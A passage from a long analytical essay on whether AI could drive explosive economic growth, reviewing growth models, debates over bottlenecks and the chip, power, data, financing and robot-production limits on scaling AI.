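Coey doubts that past automation is a good guide, and argues that the model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Its data cover decades in which AI did little, and leave out most of what people have learned about AI in the past three to five years. Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development ahead of everything else.

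The model also holds fixed how hard it is to find new ideas. Coey thinks AI may change this by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If 1% more research spending raised the stock of ideas by half a percent instead of a third of a percent, Φ in the cautious simulation would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would explode. But with growth starting at 2%, the explosion would be 116 years away under the simplified formula. Better research would bring fast growth soon only if the improvement were very large or machines also took over tasks more quickly.

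Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This changes less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti's model already lets a machine replace a person completely within a task and treats a new method of doing a task as an improvement in the machines. Digital workers would speed up growth by entering tasks that today's machines cannot do, which is the same as a higher automation rate. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model.

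The main remaining dispute is over the automation rate, which the blog Bayesian Investor challenges. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. The blog's author thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another, but that the effect was still too small to show in those data. The author expects capable general-purpose robots by around 2030 and forecasts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in the later version that the post discusses, has growth of 13% by then.

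By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did 19% of the tasks in private business in 2023. Halving that share would take about 40 years at the historical rate of automation, or 16 to 17 years at the computer industry's rate. To cut the share to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 42% of the remaining tasks each year, measured as a continuous rate. This is 25 times the historical rate and ten times the computer industry's.

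Bayesian Investor's main evidence for such a break is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR. But these are mostly software tasks, and extending the trend to physical work is conjecture. Robots that learn delicate movements give the conjecture some support, though robots that succeed in demonstrations are still far from being able to rewire an old house more cheaply than an electrician.

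Theory also offers a reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data. Even when the machines eventually do every task, the share left to people falls as a power law in time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, each halving would take twice as long as the last. Yet when the capital stock can also grow, the model produces explosive growth even though people's share of tasks still falls slowly, and wages stagnate in the long run.

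According to Future Economist, Jones told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about how AI would develop over the past few years. But Jones questions how quickly a task can be fully automated once machines can nearly do it. The example in the May slides is self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005. More than 20 years later, people still do most of the driving. For most of that time, however, engineers had to build driving software almost from scratch, without general-purpose AI, so the delay is weaker evidence of how long it will take to automate tasks that machines begin to learn now.

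## What is the case for explosive growth despite bottlenecks?

Labour differs from other major inputs because an economy can't get more of it by investing. A firm can order more machines, but a country that wants more workers must attract them from elsewhere or wait about twenty years for children to grow up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace people in most or all tasks would remove this limit. They think explosive growth is about as likely as not if such AI arrives this century. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

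### When an economy can build its workers

If an economy with a fixed stock of ideas doubles its machines, buildings and workers, it can run a second copy of everything it does, and output doubles. Today investment can add machines and buildings but not workers, so each new machine has fewer people to work with it and adds less output than the one before. If investment could also buy AI workers, output would keep pace with investment and growth could continue at a steady rate.

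New ideas make growth accelerate. Any number of people can use an idea at once, which isn't true of a building. A larger economy can pay for more research, and the results make all its machines and workers more productive. Doubling the inputs therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

The strength of this effect depends on two numbers. The first, *r*, is the long-run percentage rise in the stock of ideas when research spending rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is close to the value in Jones and Tonetti's model. The second, *d*, is the percentage rise in output when everything the economy can build rises by 1% and ideas stay the same. Since research spending rises with output, the total effect of 1% more inputs is *d*/(1 − *r*) percent. This is more than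 1% if

*r* + *d* > 1.

If the economy can build all its inputs, *d* is 1, the total effect is 1.47%, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.8. In the example below, the economy always invests the same share of its output, nothing wears out, and the first doubling of inputs takes ten years.

| Inputs | Ideas | Output | Years until inputs double again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
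| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 21 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 59 | 2.7 |

Output grows by about 9% a year at first and by more than 30% a year after 26 years. The doubling times add up to 36 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. Real growth would accelerate later than the formula implies, because research takes time to pay off.

The same inequality helps explain why electricity and computers didn't cause explosive growth. They left people as the only general-purpose workers, so *d* covered only machines and buildings and was about a third. Together with *r*, that makes about 0.65, well short of 1.

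*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that such models are extremely sensitive to returns to scale, with growth fading if returns are slightly too low and exploding if they are slightly too high. That is true in the long run, but in this model *d* can fall from 1 to 0.68 before growth stops exploding. The reply also cites Bloom's finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years. However, the estimate of 0.32 for *r* comes from the same research and already reflects that decline. When *d* is 1, *r* would have to fall to zero to prevent an explosion, and the think tank expects this to happen unless there is a major breakthrough.

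A better reason to doubt that 0.32 would still hold with millions of AI researchers is that research teams can't all work usefully at the same time, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. And if two teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing.

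Trammell therefore extends the usual model to include the technology for dividing and coordinating research. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead as before. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, growth may rise only to a higher steady rate. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, but says there has been very little research on how fast this technology improves.

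### Two arguments that don't need new ideas

Growth could become very fast even without new ideas. In a review of economic research on AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could make more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be. With technology held constant, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if building an AI worker costs no more than

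$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. One estimate of the human brain's computing speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second. From the price of chips, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker with that speed at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past.

That conclusion depends heavily on the price of chips. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, uses a price of about $30,000 for a chip of this speed, which raises the required saving rate to 32%. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, as higher estimates suggest, the economy would have to save all its output even at Erdil and Besiroglu's price. They also leave out the cost of robots and most of the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. They say the required saving rate doubles from 20% to 40%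 if equipment wears out at 30% a year. But they expect the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years, which would make computing 16 times cheaper in a decade. I find the argument weak at the prices they start from and much stronger if AI able to do the work arrives ten or twenty years later.

Their other argument applies even if people always have to do some tasks. If machines do everything else in practically unlimited amounts, and all workers move to the remaining share *f* of tasks, output rises by a factor of

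(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left, the gain is a hundredfold, as in the earlier ten-task economy. This gain happens only once, but growth could be explosive while it lasts. The table shows how many years of 30% growth each gain would provide.

| Tasks left to people | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | Years of 30% growth | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
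| 25% | 7-fold | 8 | 16-fold | 11 |
| 10% | 27-fold | 13 | 100-fold | 18 |
| 5% | 72-fold | 16 | 400-fold | 23 |

The speed of automation matters as much as how far it goes. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines have historically taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, they would need about 135 years to take over 90% of the tasks people do. A 27-fold gain spread over that time adds only 2.4% a year.

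The gain could also be smaller, because AI labour won't be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated at the time that all the world's computing hardware could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

### Nine objections and their verdicts

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen and give a rough probability that each would prevent it.

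| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rewards are enormous, and rules get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | The economy has room to grow at least a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Machines take over tasks too slowly | The process is unlikely to take more than 30–40 years, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | 10–33% |
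| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to work alone | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with σ near 1/3 | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP figures have been small and mostly unbiased | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | A growing stock of AI workers may be enough | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | The preference would have to cover many tasks and be very strong | 1–10% |
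| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit growth | The economy is still far from those limits | 1–10% |

If these risks were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are linked. Several depend on a low σ, for example, and very capable AI could help overcome many at once. This makes it more likely that none of them prevents explosive growth, but it also means one wrong assumption could undermine several of the replies.

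The shortage of other inputs is the objection closest to the bottleneck argument. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has met one new bottleneck of this kind, the limit on population growth. From this they estimate a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at particular inputs.

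Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the economy could expand about a hundredfold without using resources more efficiently, which is enough for almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

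But we can infer little from this about how quickly anyone could build the cities and power stations. On capital, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate worldwide. They think this is feasible with AI's help, but China's experience doesn't confirm it. The speed of building chips and robots is a separate question.

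A threshold of 0.68 for *d* means that inputs nobody can build, such as land, could account for almost a third of the economy without preventing an explosion. This threshold is also a problem because Erdil and Besiroglu's equations keep *d* constant as the economy grows. If land and machines are complements, land's share of income rises as machines become plentiful, and *d* falls. Growth could then start to accelerate but lose its increasing returns before reaching 30%. They acknowledge that the acceleration might be short, but they don't estimate how complementary the inputs are.

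### Can people find ways round the weak links?

In a 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, gave a 10–20% chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would lead to economic growth at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. His opponent, Besiroglu, put the chance at 65%.

Clancy built on Aghion and colleagues' point that a few unautomated tasks can hold back invention. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks. But if every task also takes 1% more work each year because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over tasks much faster or eventually do them all. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require one of these, and expected both.

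Besiroglu first replied that full automation removes the last weak link, so strong bottlenecks could delay explosive growth but would make it more sudden. He saw no reason why AI that could do almost everything would leave a convenient set of tasks for people. Clancy answered that dockworkers, factory workers and human calculators had all lost tasks to machines while growth stayed steady. Besiroglu thought AI was different because engineers had to design each earlier machine for a narrow use, whereas a model trained with more computing power can learn many tasks at once.

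Besiroglu also argued that the gains could be large before automation was complete. If AI did 75% of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human labour. This result depends heavily on σ. In the standard formula, if nobody changes tasks, tripling the number of digital workers is enough when σ is 0.5. Besiroglu's tenfold figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.34, and when σ is one third or below, no number of digital workers is enough. The argument is less sensitive to σ if people can move to the remaining tasks, but the overall gain is then only sevenfold when σ is 0.3.

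The second reply, like Coey's, was that scarcity gives people a reason to look for ways around it. Engineers could test hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for one to fail before building the next, and simulations could replace some experiments. Besiroglu also set a demanding test for claims that a resource would hold back growth. The economy must need the resource, even advanced technology must struggle to replace it, and a huge effort must fail to increase its supply tenfold.

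Clancy responded that rising wages had rewarded automation for more than a century, and that research spending had increased without speeding up economic growth. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" instead of one decisive shortage. Robots might lag behind software in one industry, while another might lack training data or have to wait for crops to grow. Some customers would want a human teacher, and licensing rules would protect some professions. Politicians and advertisers might use AI mainly to compete with one another, with little benefit to anyone else.

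I think Clancy is right that Besiroglu's test is too narrow, because many small delays can add up even if no single resource passes it. But a long list of possible delays doesn't show that they will last for decades. Besiroglu's answers are just as speculative, because nobody knows how many experiments AI could replace with simulations or run at the same time.

The last reply is that consumers will buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where consumers insist that humans do 10% of tasks. They think a σ of about 0.7 is realistic, which would let output rise about 3,000-fold. With σ = 0.3, the same formula gives 27-fold. Clancy thought that industries with explosive progress would probably become cheap and shrink to a small share of GDP. That is correct whenever σ is below 1, so the reply is weak unless people can easily replace scarce goods with cheap ones,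 or AI creates new products that they value more.

By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered anything between 25% and 75% reasonable. Clancy expected AI to raise growth but did not trust economic models to predict a world so different from the one they describe.

### Feedback between software, hardware and the wider economy

The models discussed so far treat technology as a single stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can speed up software research.

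An invented example shows why the links between software and hardware matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and a 0.5% improvement in hardware, while a 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.6% improvement in hardware and a 0.5% improvement in software. Software alone could not sustain an explosion, because each gain would be only 60% as large as the last. But if both improve by 1%, the next round improves both by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

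Davidson and colleagues combine this technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. The inequality *r* + *d* > 1 is a simple version of this condition. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

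This weakens the claim that machines must do nearly everything before growth can explode. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks remain harmless only if machines take over further tasks fast enough. The six years start when software research is fully automated, not today.

*GATE* focuses on investment in AI. In its model, the economy spends part of its output on chips and research, which increases effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers use this compute to train AI that can do more tasks and to run more digital workers. Both raise output, which pays for further investment.

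*GATE* permits only values of σ below 1 between labour tasks, because one of its purposes is to study bottlenecks. Fast growth in the model therefore comes from AI gradually taking over all the tasks, until investment can expand the whole supply of labour. Users can choose whether displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or never work again.

*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which makes its growth projections conservative. Its investment projections are optimistic, because its basic version assumes a planner who knows the future and chooses the best path for society. Users can add uncertainty and make the planner undervalue research. The model's treatment of bottlenecks outside labour also favours growth. It combines labour with capital and a fixed input, such as land, using an elasticity of substitution of 1, so scarce land can slow growth but never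 cap output.

The speed of automation in *GATE* depends on a very uncertain guess about how much computation it takes to train AI that can do every task. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and begins to take over more when training a model uses about 10³⁰·⁵ effective operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15% of tasks, until AI can do them all at 10³⁶·⁵. At five tenfold increases a decade, the pace that *GATE* takes from recent trends, going from 10% of tasks to all of them would take about 12 years. But the plausible range for the endpoint runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 million, so the model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

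### What each side would have to give up

If explosive growth occurs, economists who stress weak links would most likely have to give up the premise that AI will leave important tasks to people for a long time. They could still hold that tasks are complements. A low σ would even help explain why growth stayed modest until machines took over the last tasks.

If growth stays slow after AI can do most cognitive work, Erdil and Besiroglu would have to give up either the claim that machines can take over the remaining tasks within a few decades or the claim that the economy can expand its other inputs quickly enough. They could still be right that AI workers would create increasing returns to scale once they are available for every task.

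The disagreement depends mostly on how quickly AI moves beyond computer work and how fast companies can build the chips, robots and power stations it needs.

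## How far do chips, power and money limit the growth of AI?

Companies already add computing power much faster than factories and power grids normally grow. The AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the combined computing power of those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the increase was about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

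Some limits on this growth, such as the speed of light in a fibre-optic cable, can't be changed with any amount of money or time. Others only slow it down. A new power line may take ten years, for example, but anyone willing to pay and wait can have one. Nearly all the shortages that AI companies face today are of this second kind. They still matter, because a few years is a long delay for something that more than doubles every year.

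### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, examined whether developers could keep increasing the size of their largest training runs fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

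| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power, drawn from several regions | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in communication between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue, with power running short first and chips second.

Training compute has kept to the trend so far. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would take 2.3 years, which is about the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Grok 4's in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures, so larger runs have probably happened since.

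Part of this growth can't continue, however. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of it to longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Once durations stop rising, growth falls from 4.8-fold to about 3.4-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster.

The 2024 study was too cautious about power. It envisaged single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, but Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had about 1.1 GW by the spring of 2026. The record for one site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace the first 5 GW site would open in early 2028. The study's central estimate also had all US data centres together growing by 50 GW between 2024 and 2030. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March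 2026, expected about 20 GW of new US capacity in that year alone. (Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.)

### Chips and memory

A shortage of any one of three things can limit the production of AI chips: logic circuits that do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic.

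Packaging was the tightest of these until early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of it, expanded its capacity from roughly 14,500 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later. That is almost a fivefold rise, while even the fastest case in Epoch AI's 2024 study had capacity doubling each year, or fourfold over two years.

Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all of it, have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The four chip designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two thirds of the increase went on memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory's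 share of the total rose from 52% to 63%. Under the bottleneck argument, a scarce component should take a growing share of spending, but part of the rise may come from newer chips carrying about twice as much memory as older ones.

Even this constrained supply could support a large AI workforce. Memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once, using the best models, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 limit of 100 million simulated workers falls within that range. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because an agent can work day and night but can't yet do everything a worker does.

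Advanced logic chips are likely to become scarce next. Patel expects the main limit by 2030 to be the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML builds about 70 a year and will build just over 100 a year by 2030, according to Longport's account of the interview. That is growth of roughly 9% a year, while AI customers want 150% more computing power every year.

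About 3.5 of these machines can make enough chips in a year for 1 GW of data centres. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another summary of the interview, estimates that there will be about 700 machines by 2030, enough for at most 200 GW a year. That is close to a firm limit for this decade, because ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly either. But 200 GW is ten times what the United States is adding in 2026.

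AI companies can approach that ceiling by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. If AI's use of wafers grows 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over two years to rise eightfold, from 12% of advanced logic to all of it. Better chip designs would extend that period of growth by getting more computing out of each wafer, but phone makers won't give up all their wafers, which would shorten it.

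### Electricity and construction

Larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) gives these estimates.

| Project | Investment in computing at which it becomes necessary | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
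| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Exceptions exist: xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Epoch AI argued that these delays would slow the growth of computing because investors want to see a return before they pay for something ten times bigger. If investors wait for each tenfold step to finish, computing can grow 3.2-fold a year with a lead time of two years, but only 1.7-fold a year with a lead time of four and a half years. On this reasoning, one AI company would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing around 2035, rather than in about 2030 as the trend implies.

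This slowdown hasn't reached the leading AI companies. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Epoch AI had assumed 2.2-fold growth for OpenAI. Patel says part of Google's 2026 spending is already going on deposits for turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029.

AI companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI computing power in 2025, so taking a larger share can increase their computing power at most three- to fivefold. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that speeding up that supply's growth would take "dramatic economic changes", with spending already near $1 trillion a year.

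Electricity is the most disputed of the physical limits. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill for lack of power. Patel, however, thinks that power in the United States won't be a problem. Epoch AI's 2024 study supports Patel on cost, estimating that even in 2030, powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves. It also estimated that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years.

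The power grid takes longer to expand. In 2024 a new US power plant had to wait about five years for a grid connection, a transformer took up to two years to arrive, and a long-distance line took about ten years to complete. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, and the largest data centres still go from empty land to operation in less than two years. So the shortage of grid capacity has delayed some projects but has not stopped the overall expansion.

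That could change before 2030. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 28% more efficient each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, the power needed for new chips roughly doubles annually. Starting from 20 GW in 2026, the United States would have to add about 290 GW in 2030. All its power stations had a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW when Epoch AI did its study, and its boom in building gas power stations from 2000 to 2010 added 25 GW a year. The country could supply enough power for a few more of these doublings, but probably not four. ASML's machines would fall short at about the same time, since they couldn't make enough chips for the whole world to use 290 GW.

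### Training data and the speed of light

Spending more money can't add much to the supply of text written by people. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had about 500 trillion and was on course to grow only 50% by 2030.

This 30-fold reserve of data allows much more than 30 times as much computing, because the most efficient way to use more data is to enlarge the model in proportion. Training a model 30 times as large on 30 times the data takes 900 times as many operations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. This is still less than half of what the fourfold trend requires in 2030. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* therefore predicts that developers will run short of text after 2028, just as growth in computing slows.

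A shortage of text need not stop AI from improving. Images and video might triple the supply of data, and models can also generate training data. Epoch AI estimated that generating data this way would roughly double the computing needed for a training run. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It is much less certain that it works as well for other tasks, so a shortage of data may limit what AI learns more than it limits how much computing developers can use.

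The speed of light sets a firmer limit. When data centres across the United States train one model together, they must exchange results after every batch of data. Epoch AI assumed an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, on which each exchange takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, this caps the run at about 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the projection for 2030. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach the cap just over four years after 2030, though larger batches would raise it.

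### Can the money keep up?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. Most of this capital spending, or capex, goes to AI. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the expected 2026 total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level.

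Going from $410 billion to $740 billion is an increase of 80%. Four more years at the same rate would give

$740 billion × (740/410)⁴ ≈ $7.9 trillion in 2030.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and might reach $150 trillion by then, including inflation. The four companies' spending would rise from 0.6% of world output to about 5%. Since the world invests about a quarter of its output, they would account for a fifth of all investment, a total that includes houses and railways. In 2033 they would spend more than the whole world invests today. Growth of 80% a year therefore can't last far into the 2030s unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

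Forecasters expect a slowdown well before that. S&P Global projects that the four companies and Oracle will spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which implies growth of only about 19% a year, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If spending grew 80% a year, the four alone would spend almost $17 trillion. However, S&P had already raised its projection by half a trillion dollars since August. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expected spending across the whole industry to grow about 40% a year, from just over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028.

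The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their income. In June, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capex was growing by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, was growing by 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. By late October, analysts expected the group's capex to exceed its cash flow in each financial year from 2026 to 2028.

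To spend more than they earn, the companies must use up savings, borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to hold them back soon, citing Anthropic as an example. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion for it: $34.5 billion for chips and about $15 billion for data centres.

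A company set up to finance the chips borrows the money, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but charged 8.5%.

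The Information, by contrast, calls capital the primary bottleneck, rather than computing. It cites projected demand for 156 GW of data centres by 2030, at a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, for a total of nearly $7 trillion. Its article accompanied a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, so raising money is probably harder for them than for the industry as a whole.

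Epoch AI has the better case for the next year or two. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. According to Patel, it has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, which costs $10–15 million. Lenders will keep financing chips that earn several times their cost.

The case is weaker for 2030. If the four companies' cash flow matched their spending in 2026 and then grew by 23% a year, it would cover only about $1.7 trillion of the $7.9 trillion. They would have to raise the other $6 trillion in a single year, over 100 times the Anthropic loans. Guarantees don't solve this, because the guarantors depend on AI too. Google guarantees the rent on Anthropic's data centres, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is due to run out of spare cash flow in early 2027. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the guarantors would have to pay just as they were losing income.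 Patel and the podcast's host also discussed whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

According to S&P Global (2026), such booms usually end when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. The limit on investment in AI therefore depends mainly on what AI earns, and it will rise as long as customers keep finding profitable new uses for AI.

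### Robots that build robots

AI runs on chips and power, but to do physical work it also needs machines that can act. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Production is doubling every six months, but the base is so small that this rate is weak evidence about future growth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work.

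Denain and Rivière start from earlier surges in demand. During the Second World War, US production of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. They write that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

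Most parts of a humanoid robot would not limit production. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. Even if all suitable reducers went into humanoids, current output would only be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people run the expansion and robots don't yet help build robots.

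*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, drops both assumptions. At first AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Better instructions would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would triple output, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Robots would then take over the physical work. With today's technology, the robots and their factories could double about once a year, compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

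In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast the economy could copy itself if labour were free. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought interview about this work, Binder argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

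How quickly capital can double depends mainly on how much of it the economy needs to produce its output and how much of that output is reinvested. With the values from Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling would take about two years even if all output were reinvested. For capital to double in one year, the economy would have to need only about 1.35 years' worth of output in capital, instead of 2.5. That is conceivable if robots keep factories running day and night and nobody needs new offices. But even then, doubling would take more than two years if half of output went to consumption.

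Construction time and scarce parts such as reducers add to these figures, at least in the early rounds. The starting level of production also matters. Billions of people do physical work today, and if factories made 10 million humanoids in 2030 (the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range) and doubled production every year after that, they would complete the billionth in 2036.

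## How much do firms, laws and slow experiments delay the gains?

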